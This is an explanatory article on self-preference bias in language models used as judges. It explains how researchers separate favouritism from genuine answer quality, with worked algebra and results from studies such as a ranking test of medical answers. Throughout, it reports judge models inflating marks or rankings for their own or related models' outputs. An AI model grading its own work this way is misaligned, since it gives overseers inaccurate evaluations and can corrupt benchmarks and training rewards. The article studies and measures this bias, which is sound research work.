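# Self-preference bias in language models that judge their own model family

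## What is self-preference bias, and why do models judge models?

Self-preference bias is the tendency of a language model to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2023, developers have also used language models as graders. They show a model one answer and ask how good it is, or show it two and ask which is better. The model that grades is the judge, and the model that wrote the answer is the generator. Sometimes one model fills both roles, and it may then grade its own answers too generously.

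### Why developers hand the grading to models

A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, but much of what people ask of a chatbot has no single right answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) built a test of 80 two-part questions, many of them open-ended. In one, the chatbot must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The researchers saw no practical way to write a program that grades the replies, and older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference text did not help either. People can grade the replies, but this is slow and expensive.

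So they tried GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. When they set ties aside, GPT-4 picked the same winner as a human expert in 85% of comparisons, while two human experts agreed with each other in 81%. These results did a lot to make model judges respectable. Agreement was lower with ties counted, at 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where random choice would give 33%.

Using a model as the judge can save a lot of time and money. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which AI agents try to reproduce published machine-learning research from scratch. Grading one attempt can take a human expert tens of hours, while a model judge does it for about $66. Measured against human experts' grades, that judge reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 penalises both undeserved passes and missed ones, and a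 perfect score is 1. The number of judgments needed matters as much as the price. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used 13,760 judgments for a single study of medical answers, each covering eight answers or conversations, and calls human review on that scale untenable.

A model can grade cheaply but badly. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025), GPT-4o reviewed all 290 submissions to a conference in about two and a half hours for $104, but its selection had a 38.6% similarity to the papers the conference accepted.

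### Where the verdicts go

Model judges are most visible in benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. Many popular benchmarks come with an official judge. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, lists some of these defaults in its cost accounting, including GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, and GPT-4 for MT-Bench, the test by Zheng and colleagues. By default, then, an OpenAI model tested on any of these is judged by a model from the same company.

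The verdicts also go into training. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to get better at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. It scored 2.74 out of 10 before fine-tuning and 5.95 after fine-tuning on about 3,000 conversations. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same fine-tuning raised its score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues think a few thousand conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers without teaching it much else, so a higher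 mark from a judge may partly reflect a change in style.

In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model judge can assign the reward, or it can choose answers for the data used to train another model's preferences. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a model trained on its own judgments may get better at satisfying its own preferences without getting better at the task.

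Finally, people use the verdicts to decide which model or method is better. The resulting ranking can be sound even when a judge scores its own family. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), researchers ran one agent on four models, including ones from the GPT and Gemini families, and had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 score its explanations. On one measure, each judge scored its own family slightly higher than the other judge did (0.73 against 0.67 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 against 0.85 for Gemini), but both ranked the four models in the same order. On another measure, the GPT judge scored GPT's explanations lower than the Gemini judge did. The researchers found no consistent self-preference, and as a precaution they used the lower of the two scores for every example.

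### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In a typical item from MT-Bench, the question is about business etiquette in Japan, and the judge compares two lists of advice on bowing, business cards and gifts. In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, such as 7 out of 10. With a rubric, the judge marks each criterion on a list as met or not met. A criterion can be as simple as "no commas", or it can require that a medical reply send the patient to a doctor soon enough.

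Each format has drawbacks. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. For each question, eight models make 28 pairs and sixteen make 120. Direct scoring needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores tend to shift when the judge changes. Rubrics are laborious to write. The one for PaperBench breaks 20 research papers down into 8,316 pass-or-fail items and combines them in a tree, where each heading gets the weighted average of the items below it. If a heading has two items with weights 3 and 1, and only the heavier one passes, the heading scores 75%.

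Whatever the format, the judge may also get a reference answer to compare against. The judge needs checking too. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) treats it as a part of the test that must be validated against physicians before anyone uses it to compare medical models.

### What "self" means, and what a family is

Pombal and colleagues, among others, use "self-preference bias" to mean the extra leniency a judge shows its own answers compared with answers from unrelated models. High marks for its own answers aren't enough to show bias, because the answers may be good or the judge may be lenient with every model. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20% of the failed items in answers from unrelated models. If it also wrongly passes 20% of the failed items in its own answers, it is lenient but not biased toward itself. If it wrongly passes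 30% of them, the extra 10 percentage points are self-preference bias.

A judge may also overrate other models in its own family, a tendency called family preference. A family is a line of related models from one developer that usually share a design and much of their training data. Google's Gemma 3, for example, comes in versions with 27, 12 and 4 billion parameters. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by ensuring that no judge graded its own text. Family boundaries are unclear because many models learn from text that other models wrote or from much the same data, and Pombal and colleagues say that how to define and measure relatedness is an open question.

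Self-recognition differs from self-preference. It is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by other models or by people. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) use "self" in both terms only to mean that the same underlying model produced the text and graded it, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. The judge works from a different prompt than the generator did and, in experiments of this kind, has no record of having written anything.

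A model can therefore prefer its own text without recognising it. Similarly, a person may find letters written in the phrasing they grew up with clearer and more sensible, without knowing who wrote them. Panickssery and colleagues ran the first substantial experiments on whether recognition drives the preference.

### Position and length

Judges have other biases that can be mistaken for self-preference, and every careful experiment has to control for two of them.

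Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. With the two answers on Japanese etiquette, GPT-4 judged whichever came first to be more detailed. To measure the effect, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. They note that this was a hard test, because even people struggle to tell such answers apart. But the problem persisted with easier material and newer models. Awuni and colleagues used open models from 2024 as judges and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. For Google's Gemma 2, the figure was 78.8%.

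If a judge picks a given answer with probability *p* each time, regardless of the order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. A disagreement rate above 50% therefore cannot come from indecision alone, and the order must be affecting the choice. If an experimenter always put the judge's own answer first, a preference for the first answer would look exactly like favouritism.

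The usual fix for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. This cancels the position effect, but it also turns every pair on which the verdicts disagree into a tie, discarding any real preference the judge had on that pair.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding any information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original one. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges preferred padded answers, Claude leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that grade answers about images were even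 more susceptible to length than to position. Length bias can be mistaken for self-preference, because a model that writes long answers and also prefers them will rate itself highly, but it would rate any other wordy model highly too.

### The reports of 2023

Three papers from 2023 drew attention to the subject, each giving it a different name. The models they studied are now long out of date.

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement" from social psychology to describe model judges favouring their own answers. They found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, both models also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself at all. They concluded that their data could not settle whether the bias existed, and noted that it is hard to test because one cannot easily rewrite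 an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

In September 2023, Koo, Lee and colleagues used the term "egocentric bias" for a model's preference for its own answers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Sixteen models answered 50 questions and then judged the answers in pairs, with the names hidden and both orders tried. GPT-4 preferred its own answer 78% of the time and ChatGPT 58%, against 24% for random choice. But GPT-4 was compared with much smaller models, so it should have won most of the comparisons anyway, and Koo and colleagues concede that the better models may simply have written better answers. They checked quality with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text, which gave the models nearly equal scores. A measure that barely separates GPT-4 from small open models probably misses much of what makes an answer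 good, so the check does little to rule out that explanation.

In November 2023, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin) tested twenty evaluators that score a text by how probable it is under the model's own predictions, instead of asking the model for a judgment. On summaries of 500 news articles from each of two collections, the evaluators tended to give their highest scores to summaries written by the models they were built on. This is almost to be expected, since a model tends to generate text that it assigns high probability. The effect was stronger when generator and evaluator matched in size and fine-tuning, and when the evaluator had only the source article and no human-written summary. Some evaluators also tended to score longer summaries higher.

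Later evidence on these early findings is mixed. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings stayed statistically significant after accounting for judges' unreliable votes on questions the judges cannot answer themselves. But all eight of the 2026 models that Ansari and colleagues tested ranked their own medical answers higher than the other judges did.

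### Circular evaluation

Suppose an examiner teaches a pupil from a textbook he wrote, and the book contains a mistake. The pupil repeats the mistake in the exam, and the examiner marks it correct. Nobody has cheated, but the mark is worthless on that point because the examiner shares the fault that the exam was supposed to find. This is circular evaluation, in which a test's verdict depends on the thing being tested or on something with the same faults.

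Model judges easily fall into self-preference bias. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was bad at grading mathematics, partly because the wrong answers it was shown misled it even on problems it could solve. Their best remedy was to have GPT-4 first solve each problem separately, then grade using that solution as the answer key. This reduced grading failures from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. But when GPT-4's solution is wrong, an answer with the same mistake will match the key, and GPT-4 is the model most likely to make that mistake.

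Self-preference bias is a form of circular evaluation that researchers can measure by having a model from a different family judge the same output and comparing the scores. The comparison is only as good as the second judge's independence. If both judges learned the same mistake in training, their scores will agree and the comparison won't detect it.

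## How can favouritism be told apart from better answers?

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with those of other models and picks its own 90% of the time. It could be biased, or its answers could be better, and more verdicts from the same judge won't show which. Telling the two apart requires a separate estimate of how good the answers are.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, which tested ten recent models. Each model repeatedly picked 20 story ideas from a list of 200, and then all ten scored every selection on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made it. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but this may reflect quality as well as favouritism, because nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3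 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than the others, which could mean that it underrates its own selections or that it picks weak ideas and scores them accordingly.

Researchers estimate the quality of answers using other judges, a reference verdict, or human scores that they feed into a regression. Each method relies on an assumption that can fail.

### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

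The clearest worked example is Awuni and colleagues' study of four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Each family answered the same 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gives 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments.

In each comparison, the preferred answer gets 1 point and the other gets 0, or each gets half a point for a tie. The researchers average the scores from the two answer orders, so a verdict that reverses when the order does counts as a tie. A family's support from a judge is the average number of points the judge gives that family's answers.

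| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Own family minus other families, same judge | Own judge minus other judges, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.056 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The obvious way to look for bias is to check whether a judge supports its own family more than the others. In a grid of support figures with judges as rows and answering families as columns, this comparison stays within a row. The four figures in a row always add up to 2, because each judge gives one point per pair and each family appears in three of the six pairs. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, which leaves an average of 0.460 for the other three families. With a difference of +0.160, the Qwen judge looks strongly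 biased. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, so it looks almost perfectly fair.

Favouritism can be told apart from better answers by checking whether a family's own judge supports its answers more than the other three judges do. Qwen's answers got 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others. Yi's answers got 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others. Both differences are 0.076, so the two judges are equally biased. The Yi judge looked fair only because Yi's answers were weak and the judge's extra support lifted them to about average.

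Some algebra shows why the two comparisons disagree. Write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

P(*j*, *c*) = μ + a(*j*) + b(*c*) + e(*j*, *c*)

Here μ is the overall average, a(*j*) is how generous the judge is to all families, and b(*c*) is how well the family's answers do across all judges. The last term, e(*j*, *c*), captures bias as the extra support this judge gives this family in particular. The b terms measure departures from the average, so they add up to zero across the four families. The e terms add up to zero along every row and column for the same reason.

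Now take the row comparison for family *f*, which is P(*f*, *f*) minus the average of P(*f*, *c*) over the other three families. Both parts contain μ and a(*f*), so these cancel. The b terms don't. Since all four add up to zero, the other three must add up to −b(*f*) and average −b(*f*)/3, and subtracting that from b(*f*) leaves 4/3 × b(*f*). The e terms work the same way. The result is

row comparison = 4/3 × [b(*f*) + e(*f*, *f*)]

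The column comparison is P(*f*, *f*) minus the average of P(*j*, *f*) over the other three judges. Now μ and b(*f*) appear in both parts and cancel. The a terms are all zero, because every judge hands out the same number of points and none can be more generous than another. That leaves

column comparison = 4/3 × e(*f*, *f*)

The column comparison removes b(*f*), the quality of the family's answers. For Qwen, average support across all four judges is 0.563, which is 0.063 above the midpoint of 0.5, so b is 0.063. Qwen's own judge gave 0.620, which is 0.057 above that average, so e is 0.057. The row comparison gives the sum of b and e, while the column comparison gives only e. For Yi, b is −0.060 and e is again 0.057, so they almost cancel in the row comparison.

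Awuni and colleagues also estimated each family's strength with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses wins and losses much as chess ratings do. The row figures had a correlation of 0.95 with strength, so they were close to a ranking of the families by answer quality. The column figures had a correlation of −0.24 with strength.

Both comparisons give the same average over the four families, because the b terms add up to zero, but the row comparison gives the wrong values for individual families. A developer who used it to choose a neutral judge from this group would have picked Yi, which is as biased as Qwen.

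### How large the family effect was, and whether people saw it too

With quality held fixed, every family got more support from its own judge. The average lift was 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The researchers repeated the analysis in 72 variants, changing how they treated ties, which prompts they used and how large the judges were. The lift was positive in every variant but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so its direction is much more certain than its size. It also depends on which judges are on the panel, since the average falls to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge.

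The column comparison treats the other three judges as the standard of quality, so if the Qwen judge detected a merit in Qwen's answers that the others missed, its better judgment would count as bias. Awuni and colleagues therefore had three researchers with graduate-level training in language processing label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. Before the analysis, the team dropped one researcher for failing standards it had set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

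The team could match 248 of those pairs to complete verdicts from all four judges. In these pairs, a judge's odds of supporting an answer were about 45% higher when the answer came from its own family. Accounting for the human verdict raised that figure slightly, to about 47%, when it should have lowered it if the family's answers had simply been better in ways people could see.

This is decent evidence that quality doesn't explain the lift, but it isn't conclusive. Two annotators who disagree on a third of the items miss a lot of small differences, and the judge's family may matter most when differences are small. The judges weren't a good standard either. The panel matched the human verdict on 57.1% of the 266 pairs, while always guessing the most common label would have matched 42.1%.

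A lift of this size can change winners. Awuni and colleagues used the verdicts of the full panel, with one judge from each family, as a baseline. When one of the judges shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of pairwise outcomes differed from the baseline. Some of that difference comes from changing the panel at all, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. An all-Gemma panel disagreed with the baseline on 58.3% of outcomes, but much of that reflects Gemma's strong position bias.

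These results are for open models from 2024 answering open-ended questions in English. The algebra also applies to the large commercial models, but the numbers can't be assumed to hold for them.

### When judges give marks instead of picking winners

The column comparison works here because a pairwise judge can't be generous to every model. A judge that gives marks can, and then the a terms no longer vanish, so leniency can be mistaken for favouritism and strictness can hide it. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, a GPT model called Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Ansari and colleagues therefore base their main measure on ranks.

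Another fix is to subtract twice. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents, two of the judges are also among the agents being tested. Its measure takes the gap between a judge's mark for itself and its average mark for the others, then subtracts the same gap in the other judges' marks. If a judge gives itself 8 and the rest an average of 7, while the other judges give it 7.5 and the rest 7, the gaps are 1 point and half a point, so the excess is half a point. The first subtraction cancels a judge's strictness, which lowers all its marks by the same amount, and the second cancels differences in quality.

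A judge can appear to favour itself because it is lenient with every model. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in a crisis, used three judges to score 25 models. Llama 4 Maverick gave itself much higher marks than the other judges gave it. But it was lenient with all the models, by 0.075 on average, and after correcting for this, its mark for itself was 0.009 lower than expected. None of the three judges favoured itself by more than the largest preference for another model that seemed due to chance.

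Self-preference can remain after correcting for how leniently each judge marks and how good the answers are. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, eleven models graded every conversation, including their own. The judges' average marks ranged from 0.404 to 0.720. With leniency and answer quality accounted for, all eleven models still favoured themselves, by an average of 2.6 points out of 100. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study, favoured itself most, by 12.9 points.

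That last figure may be misleading, because subtracting averages assumes that all judges spread their marks equally widely. A judge that can't tell good work from bad might give everything about the same mark. If its own work is poor, the other judges will mark that work down and it won't. The calculation counts this difference as favouritism, even though the judge would have given anyone else's poor work the same high mark. Small, weak models are the most likely to judge this way.

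Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate terms for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, which was statistically significant. But two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, barely distinguished between the selections: in every category, at least 81% of their marks fell on two neighbouring scores. Without those two, self-preference was 0.003 points. Refitting the model on all ten judges, but letting self-preference vary by judge, gave no significant effect either. The experiment shows that quality alone can produce a raw gap of a full point. It doesn't show that judges are neutral about text, because they only saw lists of ready-made ideas, with no writing style to favour.

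### Comparing the judge with a reference verdict

If there is a trustworthy verdict on which answer is better, one can measure how far the judge departs from it instead of using the grid. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" reference judge. The score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate the reference judge gives those answers.

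They derive it from a simple model of choice. Let *q* be the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival, and let *s* be the extra credit that the judge gives its own. The function σ turns a difference into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 3 becomes 95%. An unbiased judge picks the first answer with probability σ(*q*) and a biased one with probability σ(*q* + *s*). Then

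DBG = average over all questions of [σ(*q* + *s*) − σ(*q*)]

A score above zero means the judge favours itself. When *s* is small and unrelated to *q*, the score is roughly proportional to the average bias.

In one of their cases, the chat versions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B judged the same pairs of answers, one from each model. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, and Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. From these two numbers alone, we can tell that the judges differ by 2.3 points in the direction expected from self-preference, but not which one is biased. The reference gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5.

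Chen and colleagues used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference, and kept these families out of the judges under test. The judges were Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024, including both base and chat versions. The researchers sampled 500 examples from each of three collections, covering general instructions, German-to-English translation and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders.

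Small models had much higher bias scores than large ones. Base Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.6 points, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.4. Among Qwen's chat models compared with Llama-3.1-70B, the half-billion-parameter version scored 41.7 and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chat training didn't increase the bias, and in one comparison it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's score from 25.6 to 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias already exists after pretraining, because the base models scored above zero.

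They suggest that larger models score better because they are better judges, and I think the measure itself supports a stronger reading.

A judge that picks winners by coin toss can get a high DBG score without any favouritism. If a tiny model wins only 8% of comparisons with a strong rival according to the reference, the coin gives it 50%, for a DBG score of 42 points. The smallest Qwen model scored about that. The large scores of small models and base models may therefore mostly reflect poor judging. Roytburg and colleagues built a matched control to separate favouritism from poor judging.

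The score also shrinks when one model is much stronger than the other. With *s* at 0.5, a judge raises its own win rate from 50% to 62% against an equal rival, but only from 95% to 97% against a much weaker one (*q* = 3). DBG scores from different pairings are therefore hard to compare.

One way around both problems is to check that the judge is competent and then use only contests between equals. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. They tested whether each of the 20 could pick the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Then they took pairs whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 and counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders. From this they subtracted how often it chose a given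 answer in both orders when neither was its own:

bias = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a given outside answer

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs and a given outside answer in 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% and a given outside answer in 42.2%, a clear bias against itself of −0.229. The weak point is how the method decides that answers are equal. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, which is twice the tolerance. Three experts who grouped the answers by quality agreed with the automatic grouping on 79.8% of pairs, in a sample chosen to be hard.

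Pombal and colleagues carry the idea of a reference over to rubrics, by counting the items that a judge passes and shouldn't have.

### Regression on human scores

A reference score can also go into a regression, an equation that estimates several influences on a mark at once. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use this one:

judge's mark = constant + judge's leniency + β × human mark + γ × (own answer) + λ × (relative's answer) + adjustment for the criterion + error

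β measures how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones, which allows for judges that spread their marks more or less widely. The bracket after γ is 1 when the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ is the judge's bonus for its own answers. The bracket after λ is 1 only when another model from the judge's family wrote the answer, which keeps family preference separate from self-preference.

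Human marks are needed because a judge can favour its own answers and still give them about the same average mark as other answers. Suppose a judge multiplies the human mark by β = 0.8 and adds γ = 0.25 if the answer is its own. An answer that people mark at 0.5 then gets 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did. Now suppose people give the judge's own answers an average of 0.3 and all other answers 0.6. The judge's averages are 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.49 for its own answers and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the others. These averages alone would suggest no bias, even though the judge added a quarter of the scale to each of its own marks.

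Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected 5,364 answers, one from each of nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models to each of 596 prompts. Three trained raters scored each answer on six criteria, such as helpfulness and factual correctness, and so did the nine models.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inflated the scores of their own answers. The older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mostly on whether they stuck to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also inflated scores for other models in their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, did so for both older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. The bias was small, but so were the differences between models. Average scores clustered between 0.90 and 1.0, and the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was only 0.02, about the size of the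 bias.

The bias was generally larger on open-ended questions than on summaries. It hardly changed when the researchers controlled for length. It fell slightly when they dropped the weakest models, though it stayed significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results cover only models from 2024 and earlier.

The method assumes that the human marks are right on average, and that people and judges share any other preference that affects marks. If a judge likes a certain style more than people do and also writes in it, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. This matters to a developer who wants to remove the cause of the bias, but not to one who only wants to know whether the ranking is fair.

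### When the reference is wrong

Human marks are noisy. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, all three raters gave the same mark 81% of the time, but most answers got top marks, so much of that agreement would happen by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28 overall. It was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness, but only about 0.15 for conciseness and faithfulness.

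Random error in the human marks makes the regression underestimate β, so part of the effect of answer quality is counted in γ instead. Suppose the judge's answers really are 0.3 better than the others', the true β is 0.8, and half of the variation in the human marks is noise. Then γ comes out 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12 too high, and a fair judge appears to favour itself. If the judge's answers are worse than average, γ comes out too low, which can make the judge look biased against itself.

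This is somewhat worrying, because the strongest models in the study showed a positive bias and the clearest negative bias was in a weak model. Noise can't explain the whole pattern, since GPT-3.5 Turbo also had a positive bias and wasn't among the best models. But the bias measured for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably somewhat overstated.

A panel of models is more consistent than a few tired human raters, but if it shares the judge's preferences, subtracting its verdict from the judge's removes part of the bias along with the difference in quality. Chen and colleagues assume that the biases of their three reference models are small or cancel out. They compared the panel with people on 100 questions, using answers from the large and the small Llama. The panel gave the large model a win rate of 66% and people gave it 63%, and the two agreed on 74 questions. This supports using the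 panel as a rough guide, but the 3-point gap is as large as many of the DBG scores for big models, and with 100 questions the human figure is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Errors of this size could explain a score of 2 or 3 points, but not the large scores in their data.

A panel that shares the judge's preferences tends to hide bias, while noisy human marks tend to exaggerate it in strong models, so it is useful to try both kinds of reference on the same data. Spiliopoulou and colleagues did this by removing one model family at a time from the study, including its answers and its verdicts, and using that family's average marks in place of the human ones for the remaining models. The estimates were much the same. GPT and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured themselves, and Llama 3 8B still marked itself down.

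Agreement between references can't settle every case. On *K-Bench*, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from its own family, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. Sol may favour its own family, or it may have noticed something in Luna's work that the others missed. The benchmark has no verdict from outside the three judges to show which explanation is right, and *K-Bench* describes Luna's place in the ranking as the least trustworthy number in its results.

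## How large is the bias in current judges?

GPT-5.6 Sol, whose ranking of its relative Luna raised doubts in *K-Bench*, also had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges in the medical test by Ansari and colleagues. In a list of eight, it ranked its own answers almost three places higher than the other judges did. The least biased judge favoured itself by a third of a place.

### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

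Ansari and colleagues used two models from each of four developers: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and two Qwen models from Alibaba. All eight answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked on OpenEvidence, an online platform for clinicians. The questions covered 30 specialties, and each model had to answer each question as a specialist in that field.

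Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. It marked each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. Then it ranked the eight from best to worst, with no ties. The ranking didn't have to follow the marks.

The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the column comparison from the previous section applied to places in a ranking. Write r(*k*, *q*, *j*) for the place that judge *k* gives to model *j*'s answer to question *q*, and J for the number of judges. Then

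Answer Rank Bias = [sum of r(*k*, *q*, *j*) over every judge *k* except *j*] / (J − 1) − r(*j*, *q*, *j*)

If the other seven judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 5 − 2 = +3. A bias of zero means the model ranks its own answer where the others do on average. Ansari and colleagues also corrected for the order in which each judge saw the answers, and the overall result did not change.

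Across all questions and judges, the average bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer can move at most seven places in a list of eight, so this is about 17% of the possible range. The judges differed widely.

| Judge | Average place of its answers, other seven judges | Average place of its answers, own ranking | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
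|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
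| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Ansari and colleagues report the last three columns, and the two columns of places are calculated from them. Sol ranks its own answer above 89.5% of its seven rivals, so on average it puts 0.7 rivals ahead of itself and its average place is 1.7. Adding the bias of 2.94 gives 4.7, the average place the other judges give Sol's answer.

A leaderboard judged only by Sol would therefore rank Sol at or near the top, while the eight judges together rank it fourth. The size of the GPT figures matters especially because OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarking, according to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

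The figure for Claude Opus 5 is harder to interpret. The other judges already put its answers second on average, so Opus could not have scored much above +1 however biased it was. The other judges' bias can also raise Opus's score. If Opus's answer is the best and Opus ranks it first, but each of the other judges wrongly puts its own answer first and Opus's second, Opus gets a bias of +1 even though it ranked its own answer correctly. This may explain some of its 0.97, but probably not all of it, because the other judges put Opus first about two-thirds of the time and around fourth otherwise, which is lower than one misplaced answer would push it.

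If judges promote only their own answers, each judge can push a rival down by only one place, so this side effect can add at most one place to anyone's score. That is too small to account for Sol's 2.94 or Terra's 2.22.

### Why marks and win rates give different results

Answer Score Bias applies the same subtraction to marks, taking the judge's mark for its own answer minus the average mark from the other judges. Own-Answer Win Rate is the share of rival answers that the judge ranks below its own. For the same judge, one of the three measures can show a bias toward its own answers while another shows a bias against them.

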